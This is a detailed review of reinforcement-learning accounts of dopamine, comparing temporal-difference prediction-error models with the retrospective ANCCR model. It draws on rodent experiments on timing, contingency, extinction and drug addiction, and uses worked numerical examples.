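Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, recorded 120 probable dopamine neurons in eight rats. A correct choice earned a drop of chocolate or vanilla milk, which the rats liked equally. The milk came after half a second at one well and three seconds at the other, and a drop of water followed at five seconds. The researchers occasionally swapped the delays, either alone or together with the flavours. The table shows what should happen when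 milk that used to come late comes early.

| | Dip at the old time if the flavour is the same | Dip at the old time if the flavour has changed | Response to the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD with no reset | Yes | Yes | Small |
| TD in which any reward resets everything | No | No | Large |
| TD with a separate prediction for each reward | No | Yes | Small |
| Recorded neurons | No | Yes, on the first trial | Small |

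If a rat expects vanilla and gets vanilla early, it can infer that the vanilla now comes earlier. If it gets chocolate early instead, the chocolate could be a bonus, with the vanilla still to come. When the flavour had changed, the rats licked more at the original time, which is consistent with these inferences. Takahashi and colleagues also built more elaborate models with a single chain of predictions. One reproduced most of the results, but none could make the dip depend on flavour.

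The evidence for separate flavour predictions is limited because it comes from the first trial after each switch. The researchers think the rats partly generalised from one flavour to the other. But if the brain does keep separate predictions, a single broadcast error cannot train them all, as with Costa's neutral sounds.

### A network that learns its own states

To use Bayes' rule, an animal must know how hidden states follow one another and what it is likely to observe in each. Modellers often assume that animals have this knowledge. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, for instance, assumes that well-trained rats have learned both. Belief states also become unwieldy when there are many possible states, and they include distinctions that don't affect reward.

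Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether TD could build suitable states by itself. They used recurrent neural networks, whose activity z at each step depends on the latest observation and on their own previous activity:

z(now) = f(z(before), observation)

V = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

In the belief model, f is Bayes' rule and only the weights w change with learning. In the network, TD errors also adjust the connections that make up f. If the network predicts badly because it has lost information about an odour, the TD error changes the connections so that the network retains more of that information next time.

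The researchers trained networks of 50 units on Starkweather's tasks. Each network's input showed only whether an odour, a reward or neither was present, never the hidden state. After training, its prediction errors were nearly identical to those of the belief model, including the opposite trends in the two versions. The beliefs could also be partly reconstructed from the network's activity. In the uncertain version, a weighted sum of the units' activity accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the correct beliefs, up from 41 percent before training. When no reward came, activity mostly returned to its resting pattern soon after the last time a reward could have arrived. Networks trained on Babayan's task reproduced those results too.

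But networks with only two units also learned the values, although small networks poorly represented the full belief state, which had 25 probabilities. Some networks with fixed random connections did nearly as well when they learned only the weights w. So a dopamine signal that matches the belief model is good evidence that the animal uses its history to interpret the present, but weak evidence that its brain represents probabilities. The training method also sends errors back through the network's past activity, and it is unclear how the brain could do the same.

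### Why extinguished responses return

If a cue stops leading to food, an animal gradually stops responding to it, which psychologists call extinction. The response often returns after a break, and it returns quickly if the cue leads to food again. Simple TD predicts neither, because negative errors erase the cue's value and the animal would have to learn again from scratch.

Latent-cause models explain this by supposing that the animal attributes the missing food to a new hidden context. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) describes the main versions. In a 2007 model by David Redish and colleagues, the animal assigns each trial to one context, based on how closely the trial's cues and recent rewards match those it has met before. Persistent negative prediction errors make it more likely to create a new context. In Bayesian versions,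 developed by Samuel Gershman and colleagues, the animal assigns probabilities to several contexts, and large errors in either direction can lead it to infer a new one. In both kinds of model, the old context keeps its value while the animal believes it is in a different one.

Suppose food follows the cue on 90 percent of trials in the old context and 2 percent in the new one. After extinction, the animal assigns a probability of 0.1 to being in the old context, so it expects food with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108. If food then arrives, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the old context to 0.09 ÷ 0.108 = 0.83, and the expectation of food on the next trial rises to 0.75. A simple TD learner with the same starting expectation and a learning rate of 0.2 would reach only 0.29.

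The explanation is convincing for quick relearning, but it leaves the theorist a lot of freedom, because the result depends on when the animal creates a new context, and the rules for that differ between versions of the model. Jeong and colleagues have since used extinction experiments to test latent-cause models as a class.

### Whether the theory can fail

An essay in The Transmitter makes the fullest case for Vijay Namboodiri's complaint that an RPE model could fit any data. A TD model has ordinary free parameters, such as the learning rate, but the theory also doesn't specify what the states are. The essay therefore concludes that the theory's degrees of freedom are "technically unbounded".

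The mathematics supports this up to a point. Rearranging the error equation gives

V(next) = [δ − r + V(now)] / γ

For any dopamine recording, a theorist could choose a starting value and calculate a series of values that would have produced it exactly. In practice, theorists also have a lot of freedom in how they represent the wait between trials. Starkweather and colleagues treat it as a single repeating state, Hennig and colleagues use several states to impose a minimum wait, and *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* suggests a collection of equivalent states. Qian and Burrell (2025) later defended TD against a test of contingency by changing how it represents this wait.

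But TD requires an animal to have learned its values, and learning removes errors that the animal could have predicted. In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, Naoshige Uchida argues that a fair test should target properties that hold whatever the states are. One such property is that dopamine should follow changes in value. In his laboratory's teleport experiment, dopamine fell when a mouse was teleported backwards, away from the reward. Another is that dopamine should dip further when a likely reward is omitted than when an unlikely one is, and it does. Babayan's experiment also tested the belief model, because a steady rise on the second trial would have counted against it.

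Joe Paton is therefore right to distinguish refuting one model from refuting a class of models. He told The Transmitter that his group had repeated Namboodiri's tests and that RPE models could explain most of the data. Namboodiri granted the point but replied that no single version of TD captures all the known results, and that animals cannot be switching algorithms from one paper to the next. This is the stronger form of his objection, because if every experiment needs its own set of states, the success of the class is weak evidence about how the brain works. Hennig's networks partly address this objection, since the same design and learning rule produced suitable states for different tasks. But the researchers trained new networks for each task, whereas an animal has one brain. Jeong and colleagues also report that such networks could not account for their extinction results.

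Gershman says he would drop the RPE theory at once if the evidence against it were compelling enough. For belief-state TD, such evidence could come from persistent prediction errors, because errors should average zero in any situation the animal can recognise once learning is complete. The model would fail if dopamine kept rising at a fully predictable moment while the animal's behaviour showed that it knew what was coming. Well-trained mice still show a dopamine response to expected rewards, which comes close to this, although imprecise timing could explain it.

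Researchers could also estimate an animal's beliefs from its behaviour and then use them to predict its dopamine, without adjusting the states to fit the dopamine data. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* comes close to this test. Mice chose between two options while the better one changed at random. Models with Bayesian beliefs explained their choices best and also matched dopamine release better than models without beliefs. It would have been a serious problem for the theory if the models without beliefs had matched dopamine release better.

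Adding hidden states to the textbook account does not let it explain every finding about dopamine. Hidden states change what an animal expects, but the error still concerns reward, so they do not explain dopamine in the tail of the striatum that does not respond to reward. They also do little to explain Kutlu's finding that dopamine in the accumbens rose when a shock replaced sugar. The shock could have made the mouse expect more sugar, but then the mouse should also have become keener to poke its nose into the port.

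## Retrospective learning and the experiments on timing, contingency and extinction

Hidden states let TD fit many results that are otherwise hard for it to explain, but the theorist has to specify the states. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, has built a model without them called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. In this model, an animal works out what tended to come before an important event after the event happens, whereas in most theories of learning it learns what tends to follow a cue. Dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth looking for.

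### From looking back to predicting

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that predicting what follows every sight and sound is a heavy burden for an animal. Rewards are much rarer than sights and sounds, and an animal needs only a memory of recent events to search for their causes. The model they propose has five steps.

1. Some events, such as food or a shock, are meaningful to the animal from the start.
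2. When a meaningful event occurs, the animal checks which cues came before it. Over many rewards, this gives the retrospective association, the share of rewards that a cue preceded. The animal subtracts how often the cue would have been there by chance, because a sound that never stops precedes every reward without causing any.
3. The animal converts this into the prospective association, how often reward follows the cue.
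4. It combines the two into a weighted sum, the net contingency. Once this passes a threshold, the animal concludes that the cue causes the reward, and only then learns the delay between them.
5. The cue is now meaningful too, so the animal starts looking for the causes of the cue.

The dopamine response to an event reflects the event's own importance and its net contingencies with other meaningful events, adjusted for causes the animal already knows. A well-predicted reward therefore produces less dopamine than a surprising one, as RPE also predicts. In simulations, the model reproduced blocking and over-expectation. It also explains why mice keep some dopamine response to a fully expected reward, without assuming they misjudge the delay.

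The conversion in the third step uses Bayes' rule:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a cue comes before every reward, but reward follows the cue only 10 percent of the time. The table shows one hour of this, then an hour with extra rewards, then an hour with no rewards.

| | Cues | Rewards | Rewards after the cue | Looking back | Rewards per cue | Looking forward |
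|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue before every reward | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten free rewards added | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No rewards | 100 | 0 | 0 | still 1 | 0 | 0 |

Free rewards halve the retrospective association and leave the prospective one unchanged. Removing the rewards instead weakens the prospective association, so the animal stops expecting food after the cue. It updates the retrospective association only when a reward arrives, so it still remembers that food used to follow the cue.

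### Eleven tests of ANCCR against TD

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for RPE is strongest, and looked for situations in which the two models' predictions differ.

In the simplest experiment, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random, once every 12 seconds on average. In TD, the first drop should produce the largest error, because nothing predicts it, and the error should then shrink slightly as the mouse learns that sugar comes in this place. ANCCR predicts that the response to sugar will grow, because it depends on the difference between two running estimates of how often sugar comes, one updated at each drop and one updated continuously. Both start near zero, and the difference between them grows with experience.

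The dopamine response grew in every mouse and levelled off at a high value. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so Jeong and colleagues reject the idea that the mice learned only gradually that sugar was good. Eager licking does not prove that the sugar was already as attractive as it would become, but the growing response is still the hardest of the eleven results for RPE to explain. A TD error could exceed the value of the sugar if each drop made the mouse expect more drops, but that effect should fade as the mouse learns how often sugar comes. Kutlu's salience account of the same region explains the growth no better, because a stimulus should attract less attention as it becomes familiar.

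The response was also larger after longer waits, over more than 800 drops. Jeong and colleagues argue that RPE predicts the reverse, because sugar that comes sooner than expected should produce a larger prediction error. This argument is weaker, because if a TD learner treats the wait as one state that loses value while nothing happens, the prediction error should be larger after a long wait.

The other nine tests used sounds that predicted sugar.

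| What the researchers did | What conventional TD predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Paired a sound with sugar three seconds later | Dopamine at the sound grows along with licking | Dopamine grew first and had peaked by the time licking began |
| Lengthened the delay to nine seconds for good | Smaller response to the sound | No significant change |
| Looked for a dip at the old time after this change | A dip | No dip, although omitting the sugar did cause one |
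| Stopped the sugar | The response disappears along with licking | The response outlasted licking |
| Added free sugar between trials | No change, if the model ignores the wait | The response fell faster than when the sugar stopped |
| Sometimes repeated the sound before the sugar came | A dip at the second sound | A smaller burst |
| Followed the response within each trial during learning | It moves gradually from sugar to sound | It grew at the sound without moving |
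| Played two sounds in a row before sugar | The response to the second sound grows first | Both grew together, then diverged |
| Silenced dopamine neurons from the second sound until the sugar | No learning, and a dip at the first sound | Every mouse learned, with a burst at the first sound |

Some of these results refute only the simplest TD models. In a TD model that assigns value to the wait between trials, free sugar weakens the dopamine response to the sound, because it raises the value of the wait and so reduces the jump in value when the sound plays. The finding that the response did not shift earlier in time during learning conflicts with Amo's recordings, in which it did.

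The longer delay is a more serious problem. Sousa and Paton's group estimated a discount factor of 0.9 per second in mice, so six extra seconds should cut the value of the sound to 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, of what it was. Uchida's laboratory estimated 0.53 per second, which would leave only 2 percent. ANCCR predicts little change, because nine seconds is still short compared with the wait between trials.

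ANCCR can explain the apparent conflict between the silencing result and Maes and Iordanova's experiment, in which rats received no food. They silenced dopamine neurons at a familiar cue and found that the rats then learned nothing about the cue before it. In ANCCR, silencing at the second cue stops the animal from looking for that cue's causes, but if food arrives, the animal can still look back from the food to the first cue.

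Jeong and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every set of states a theorist might propose, so Paton could still be right that RPE models can explain most of the results.

### Learning in a tenth of the trials

Animals learn more from each trial when the trials are further apart. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and received sugar water about a second later. Some mice had 50 trials a day, a minute apart, and others had six a day, ten minutes apart. The researchers later added groups with other intervals between trials. They counted the trials before each mouse began licking when it heard the tone.

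| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Trials × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, the mice took about an hour and a half to learn, regardless of how many trials they had in that time. In effect, nine out of ten trials in the 60-second group taught the mice nothing beyond what the 600-second group learned. This pattern did not hold at one trial an hour, where it predicts learning in 1.3 trials.

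Dopamine followed the same pattern. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials with 60-second waits and after 3.6 trials with 600-second waits, though one group had only five mice and the other seven. In a version with shocks, when the researchers tripled the interval between shocks, mice needed a third as many pairings before they froze at the cue. The total training time needed again stayed the same, for both freezing and the dopamine response.

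The groups differed in more than spacing, so Burke and colleagues ran several controls. Mice that had six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that had 50 a day. Keeping mice on this six-trial schedule in the apparatus for another 55 minutes each day made no significant difference, so the quick learners' speed did not come just from discovering that the apparatus itself predicts nothing. Playing a different tone every minute during the ten-minute waits did not slow learning either. This makes it less likely that the mice learned by replaying each trial during the wait, because the extra tones should have competed for replay.

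The speed of learning seems to depend on the time between rewards rather than between cues. When sugar followed only half of the tones, the mice learned after 45 rewards instead of about 90. When it followed one tone in ten, a dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four that mice with ten-minute waits needed. The relevant interval also seems to be partly specific to each kind of reward. Mice that received chocolate milk twice during each ten-minute wait learned about the sugar in 12 trials, fewer than the 27 that a rule based on all rewards would predict.

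Rarer rewards did not make the mice better at the task overall. Two of the ten mice that received sugar after half the tones never began to lick in anticipation, although both developed a dopamine response to the tone. The other eight licked less than half as much as mice that received sugar every time.

These results also constrain theories that are neither TD nor ANCCR. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* presents one that compares the rate of reward during a cue with the overall rate in the setting. According to Burke and colleagues, such theories predict that omitting half the rewards does not change how many rewards an animal needs to learn, unless the theory makes rewards the trigger for learning.

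### Whether TD needs only an adjustable learning rate

A fixed learning rate cannot produce this pattern. Suppose each trial closes a fraction α of the gap between the tone's value and 1, and the mouse starts to lick when the value passes 0.5. With α = 0.0075, this takes 92 trials, which is about right for the 60-second group. The same α predicts 92 trials with ten-minute waits, which would take more than 15 hours. To learn in nine trials, the mouse needs an α of 0.075.

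ANCCR supplies a reason for the tenfold difference. Bayes' rule combines how often the cue came before reward with how common rewards and cues are, and both estimates must cover the same stretch of the past. Otherwise the animal might combine this morning's cues with the last minute's rewards. But the animal updates the first estimate only when a reward arrives. To keep its memory equally long when rewards are rare, it must give each one more weight:

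α = time between rewards / length of memory

With a memory of 8,000 seconds, α is 60/8,000 = 0.0075 in one group and 600/8,000 = 0.075 in the other.

Burke and colleagues also tested a TD learner that used the same formula. They compared models with the Akaike information criterion, which gives lower scores to models that fit closely with few parameters. The TD model scored 445.5 with a fixed rate and 352.7 with the adjusted rate, while ANCCR scored 347.2. Adjusting the rate removed most of TD's disadvantage, but the model still needed somewhat more time when trials were further apart and did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine response.

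Burke and colleagues object that the adjustment is ad hoc, because TD updates its predictions at every moment and gives no reason to scale those updates by the interval between rewards. This is a fair criticism of the explanation, but the textbook account never specified how the brain sets its learning rate. The spacing results are therefore stronger evidence against a fixed rate than against learning from successive predictions.

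Another of their findings is harder for TD to explain. In the monkey example in the first section, the value just before the juice reaches 0.5 after one trial, when the light does not yet produce any error. TD therefore predicts that the dip for missing juice will appear earlier in training than the burst at the light. In mice that received sugar after half of the tones, the order was reversed. The burst at the tone appeared after about 25 trials without sugar, and the dip for missing sugar appeared after about 107. ANCCR predicts this order, because in that model a missing reward causes no dip until the animal has concluded that the cue causes reward. TD could match the result if animals learned that a reward was coming before they learned when it would come, but that would mean abandoning the idea that value spreads gradually backward from the reward.

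### Free rewards and announced rewards

Animals respond less to a cue if rewards also arrive without it, even though the cue still leads to reward as reliably as before. Psychologists call adding these rewards contingency degradation. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, did this for one of two cues. Rats heard a tone or a white noise for 20 seconds. Each sound led to its own reward half the time, a grain pellet for one and sugar water for the other. The researchers then began delivering one of these rewards between trials as well, at the same average rate as during its cue.

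The rats began to visit the food port less during the cue whose reward was also given free than during the other cue. That cue also triggered less activity in dopamine neurons and less dopamine release in the accumbens. A TD learner with a single value cannot explain the difference, because free rewards raise the value of the wait before both cues equally. ANCCR can explain it because it keeps a separate record for each pair of events.

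When Garr and colleagues then silenced dopamine neurons at each free reward, the rats still lost interest in the cue. Silencing dopamine axons in the accumbens made no difference either. This is surprising if dopamine at a reward prompts the animal to look back at what preceded it, although the researchers' simulations of ANCCR reproduced the result.

They also stimulated dopamine neurons instead of giving food, to test whether extra dopamine could weaken a cue. Free stimulation did not change how fast the rats moved their heads during the cue. They then compared 135 measures of posture and movement and found three that differed, when chance alone would produce one or two. When they scored the videos by hand, they found that these rats turned in circles less often. The evidence that free dopamine weakens a cue is therefore limited.

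Uchida's laboratory responded with a control that separates retrospective from prospective learning. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), mice smelled odour A, which was followed by water 75 percent of the time. The researchers then added water between these trials, unannounced for one group and after a new odour, C, for another. In every 100 trials, both groups smelled odour A 40 times, received water after it about 30 times, and received water about 30 more times without it. Both groups therefore had the same prospective probability that water would follow A (75 percent) and the same retrospective probability that A had preceded water (about half), so ANCCR predicts nearly the same result for both.

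The mice licked less in response to odour A only if the extra water came unannounced. Their dopamine response to A also fell much more in the group given unannounced water. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's parameters, and none produced this pattern.

TD can produce it because the error at the odour depends on the value of the wait just before. Suppose the wait is worth 0.1 and odour A raises the value to 0.7. The error is then 0.6, ignoring the discount over a single moment. Unannounced water could come at any time, which might make the wait worth 0.3 and reduce the error to 0.4. If odour C has to come first, the water is always at least a few seconds away during the wait, so the wait might be worth only 0.15, which makes the error 0.55.

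A TD model's prediction depends on how it divides up the wait. If the model assumes that the animal times the whole wait perfectly, it wrongly predicts the same fall in both groups. The best model had a belief state with two hidden possibilities, that the next trial is some way off or that it is about to begin. Recurrent networks like Hennig's, which learn their own states, reproduced the results and developed similar states, which suggests that these are not just states theorists chose to fit the data. Qian and colleagues also report that both kinds of model can explain Garr's results.

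Explaining why the mice licked less in response to odour A requires a further assumption. The odour led to as much water as ever, so its value barely changed, and mice that lick according to value should have kept licking as before. Qian and colleagues suggest that the dopamine error itself drives some of the licking. In their 2026 work on dopamine's immediate effects on behaviour, Hennig and colleagues found that licking during contingency degradation followed dopamine rather than value.

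In a 2026 reply from Namboodiri's group, Jeong and colleagues argue that animals partly treat two cues as one when both lead to the same reward. If odour C announces the extra water, all the water still follows an odour, so a general link between odours and water survives and protects the response to A. Unannounced water weakens both this general link and the specific link between A and water. As evidence of this generalization, they point out that Qian's mice learned about odour C unusually quickly.

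This is plausible, and Qian's networks also responded to odours A and C in almost the same way. But Namboodiri's group added generalization after seeing the result, much as TD theorists add hidden states. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* calls for rivals to RPE that experiments could prove wrong. ANCCR met that standard, because Qian's experiment refuted its original form. A fair test of the revised model would signal the extra water with something mice do not confuse with an odour, such as a light. If the revised model is right, the protection should then disappear.

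### Erasing a memory with rewards

Extinction is a sharper test because the models differ on why the memory of a cue survives it. Latent-cause models attribute its survival to a switch to a new hidden context. In ANCCR, the memory survives because the animal looks back only when a reward arrives. ANCCR therefore makes the odd prediction that giving rewards without the cue should erase the memory, an effect Jeong and colleagues call retrospective extinction.

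Researchers trained mice with two tones, A and B, each of which led to sugar half the time, and then extinguished the response to tone A in different ways. The mice also had sessions in which neither tone led to sugar, before both tones led to sugar again.

| Group | How the mice lost tone A | How fast they relearned it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A without sugar | Within a few trials |
| Mixed | A without sugar, among B trials that still brought sugar | As slowly as the first time |
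| Mixed, with silencing | The same, with dopamine neurons silenced for five seconds after each reward | Quickly |
| Separate | Five days of A without sugar, then days of B with sugar | Slowly |
| Free sugar | Days of A without sugar, then days of sugar with no tone | Slowly, and B too |

After the initial training, half of the sugar had followed tone A. The standard group received no more sugar, so this share stayed at half. The mixed group received sugar only after B, so the share following A fell towards zero. Two in five mice in the mixed group never relearned A, although the group relearned B quickly.

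Latent-cause models differ in which results they fail to explain. In Redish's model, continued rewards after B make the mixed phase look like the original training, so the animal stays in the old context and unlearns A there. The model therefore fits the standard and mixed groups but not the silenced mice. Gershman's Bayesian versions and Hennig's type of network could not account for even the standard and mixed groups.

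The silencing result may not rule out an RPE account. The light pushed dopamine below its resting level after each reward, and the mice began to lick less at both tones. On an RPE account, the mice might have learned that nothing was rewarding any more and treated the situation as a new context, which would have protected the memory of A. Redish's model did not behave this way in simulations, but Jeong and colleagues accept that this could be due to the details of their implementation.

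The researchers designed the separate group to avoid this problem. These mice had the same first five days as the standard group, so a latent-cause model should already have stored the memory of A in the old context. Rewards after B, more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A, should not have changed that memory. But the mice relearned A slowly and B quickly. Ordinary forgetting could explain part of this, because the mice had received sugar after B more recently than after A. Forgetting cannot explain the results in the mixed groups, where silencing dopamine restored quick relearning on the same schedule. However, the researchers did not repeat the silencing with the separate schedule.

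The findings in silenced mice may also explain Garr's puzzling result. Garr and colleagues measured how much rats responded while free rewards were arriving, whereas Jeong and colleagues measured how quickly mice relearned later. In ANCCR, low dopamine at a reward makes the reward seem smaller, which reduces responding but leaves the memory intact. Garr's silenced rats could therefore have responded less to the cue without losing the memory. Testing how fast such rats relearn would show whether they had kept it.

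Jeong and colleagues cite an experiment by Burwell and colleagues in which removing the dips in dopamine made extinction faster. This is a separate problem for RPE, which predicts slower extinction if a dip teaches the animal to expect less. Jeong and colleagues suggest that missing a reward becomes a meaningful event, a kind of frustration, and that the dip stops the animal from linking the cue to that event. In their own data, mice with larger dips extinguished more slowly, as this would predict. But they offered this explanation after Burwell's result, and a correlation between mice could have other causes.

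In ANCCR, dopamine determines when an animal updates its memory of causes, and the size of the dopamine response is not itself a measure of how wrong a prediction was. Burke and colleagues note that this brings ANCCR close to Coddington and Dudman's proposal that dopamine sets the learning rate. The dispute with TD theorists continues. To explain the results from the separate group, TD theorists need a way for a reward to change the value of a cue that the animal has not heard for days.

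## Drug addiction as a test of the textbook account

Cocaine, amphetamine, nicotine and heroin all raise dopamine in the striatum. Cocaine blocks the transporter that takes dopamine back up, amphetamine makes axons release more of it, nicotine excites dopamine neurons, and heroin acts on those neurons indirectly through opioid receptors. If dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the brain should learn from these drugs that the outcome was better than expected, however well the user knows what to expect. The textbook account therefore offers an explanation of addiction, and researchers have tested its predictions in animals.

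### An error that learning cannot cancel

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, added a drug term to the TD error. Leaving aside how the model discounts the reward itself, the error becomes

δ = max[r + γV(next state) − V(state) + D, D]

where D is the dopamine that the drug adds by chemical means. The error is the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so it can never fall below D.

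Suppose food and a drug are both worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, γ is 1 and D is 0.2. Each trial ends with the reward. The last two columns show a drug that adds D to the error but sets no minimum for it.

| Trial | Error, food | Value of food | Error, Redish's drug | Value of drug | Error, no minimum | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
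| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.75 | 0 | 1.20 |

The value of food stops at 1, while the value of Redish's drug keeps rising by 0.1 with every dose. This unlimited growth depends on the minimum. With the extra dopamine but no minimum, the drug's value would stop at 1.2, because the animal would come to expect the extra 0.2 as well. The minimum is questionable for cocaine, which prolongs the effect of dopamine that neurons have already released. If a strong expectation silenced those neurons, there would be little dopamine for cocaine to act on.

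In the simulations, D was only 0.025 for a reward of 1, so the drug began as one reward among others and slowly overtook them. The simulated user could still choose a large enough alternative, but it had to be larger the more experience the user had with the drug. Redish suggested that this might explain why vouchers help some cocaine users to abstain, and predicted that they would work best early on. As cost rose, demand for the drug fell only about half as steeply as demand for a natural reward. Redish thought it highly unlikely that value grows without limit, because the brain adapts to drugs. When each dose made dopamine 1 percent less effective, values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was similar.

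The model also predicts that an experienced user will have two dopamine responses, one to the cue and one to the drug. Paul Phillips and colleagues had already seen both in the accumbens of rats trained with cocaine. But Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that Aragona and colleagues later found the drug response in the shell of the accumbens and the cue response in the core. If the two regions learn separately, the persistent error produced by the drug may not be the one that updates the cue's value.

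### Blocking with cocaine and nicotine

Redish's sharpest prediction from the model was that drugs should not show blocking. If a light already predicted food and a tone was then added, the light would block learning about the tone. When the reward is a drug, however, the error is always at least D, so the tone gains value on every trial.

The size of D affects how clearly an experiment would show this. The table gives the value of the tone after ten trials with both cues, using a learning rate of 0.25 for each.

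| Reward | Light already trained | Light not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | 0.50 |
| Drug, D = 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Drug, D = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

With the value of D used in Redish's simulations, the result would look like ordinary blocking. Finding blocking with a drug therefore puts an upper limit on D, but it does not rule out a small D whose effect adds up over thousands of doses.

In 2007 Panlilio and colleagues found that rats did show blocking with cocaine. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine is a poor test because it inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine strengthens their bursts. Their pharmacological point is reasonable, but Redish had built the model on cocaine.

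Jaffe and colleagues gave 134 rats either food pellets or infusions of nicotine. For some rats, a light or tone came with the reward for ten days, and then a second cue accompanied the first for four days. For the others, the first cue came at times unrelated to the reward. The rats could then press two levers, one that turned on the second cue and one that did nothing. The table shows the share of presses on the lever that turned on the cue, where 0.50 would mean that the cue did not attract the rats.

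| Reward | First cue predicted reward | First cue unrelated to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The rats showed blocking with food but not with nicotine. However, the nicotine controls (right-hand column), which should have learned about the second cue freely, did not reliably press for it more than chance. Blocking means learning less than these controls, which had learned almost nothing, so it would have been hard to detect. The difference in blocking between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant.

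The researchers then looked at the seven rats that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue. These rats scored 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second, while eight comparable rats in the food group scored 0.92 and 0.66. Only the drop in the food group was significant. In a later chapter, Redish treats this as the predicted absence of blocking in the animals most prone to addiction. That reading is too strong, since a real drop could easily go undetected in a group of seven, and the analysis had no unblocked rats for comparison.

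In 2010 Marks and colleagues tested more directly whether a drug's value keeps growing with use. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In Redish's model, the remaining lever should have gained value with every dose, however small, but these results did not fit the model either. Redish suggests that most rats keep the amount of cocaine in their bodies near a preferred level, which also explains how their rate of pressing changes with the dose.

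Only a minority of rats, like a minority of people who try a drug, come to accept almost any effort or punishment to get it. Redish therefore proposes that the 2004 model describes this minority. Choice experiments make the division plausible. In *Cocaine is low on the value ladder of rats*, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) found that most rats choose saccharin over cocaine, even though rats will press a lever more times for cocaine when it is the only reward on offer. The few that choose cocaine also tend to cross an electrified floor to get it. Nobody knows whether these rats fail to show blocking. Until someone selects them in advance and tests them, limiting the model to a minority mainly protects it from contrary evidence.

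### Animals that work for dopamine itself

Light can raise dopamine without a drug's other effects. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) showed in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* that a pulse about as brief as a natural burst is enough to make mice repeat an action. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys chose between two cues that predicted the same liquid reward, but one cue also brought dopamine stimulation. The stimulation increased the neurons' response to the reward and made the cue paired with it more valuable, much as adding D to r should.

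If learning cannot cancel the error, an animal working for stimulation of its dopamine neurons should work faster and faster until it reaches its physical limit, even when the stimulation is weak. In *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*, Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues tested this in rats that earned light pulses to their dopamine neurons. Stimulation strength was constant within each trial but changed between trials. In simulations by Peter Dayan, an uncancelled error made the work speed up within each trial. The six rats tested at medium strength instead worked at a steady or slightly falling rate, well below their maximum.

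Rats working for electrical stimulation gave similar results, but that evidence is weaker. An electrode mainly excites non-dopamine neurons, which may supply the reward r, and the brain could learn to expect that reward. The dopamine response should then disappear with learning. Dopamine still rose after each stimulation, but Shizgal and colleagues had measured dopamine and behaviour together in only two rats. *Does phasic dopamine release cause policy updates?* (Carter, Cossette and colleagues, 2024) again reports that rats work steadily, but below their maximum, for optical stimulation. The rats also learned to distinguish situations that differed only in their history of dopamine stimulation.

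Dayan has suggested how the textbook account could survive. The light reaches only some dopamine neurons, and the others might fire less when the animal expects stimulation, bringing the total error back to zero. But dopamine neurons normally fire only three to five times a second, so many would have to stop firing to offset each one that the light excites. Campbell's mice did learn to expect stimulation, but the learned signals were probably too small to cancel it.

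Gradual forgetting could also limit growth. If each stimulation adds 0.1 to a value that otherwise decays by 5 percent per trial, the value settles at 2, where gains and losses balance. With stimulation half as strong, it would settle at 1, so the rats would work at different steady rates depending on the strength of stimulation. But they should still speed up until the value settles, so the speeding up would have to be too brief for the researchers to see. Neither explanation conflicts with the unblocking experiments, which need the artificial error to stay positive only during training.

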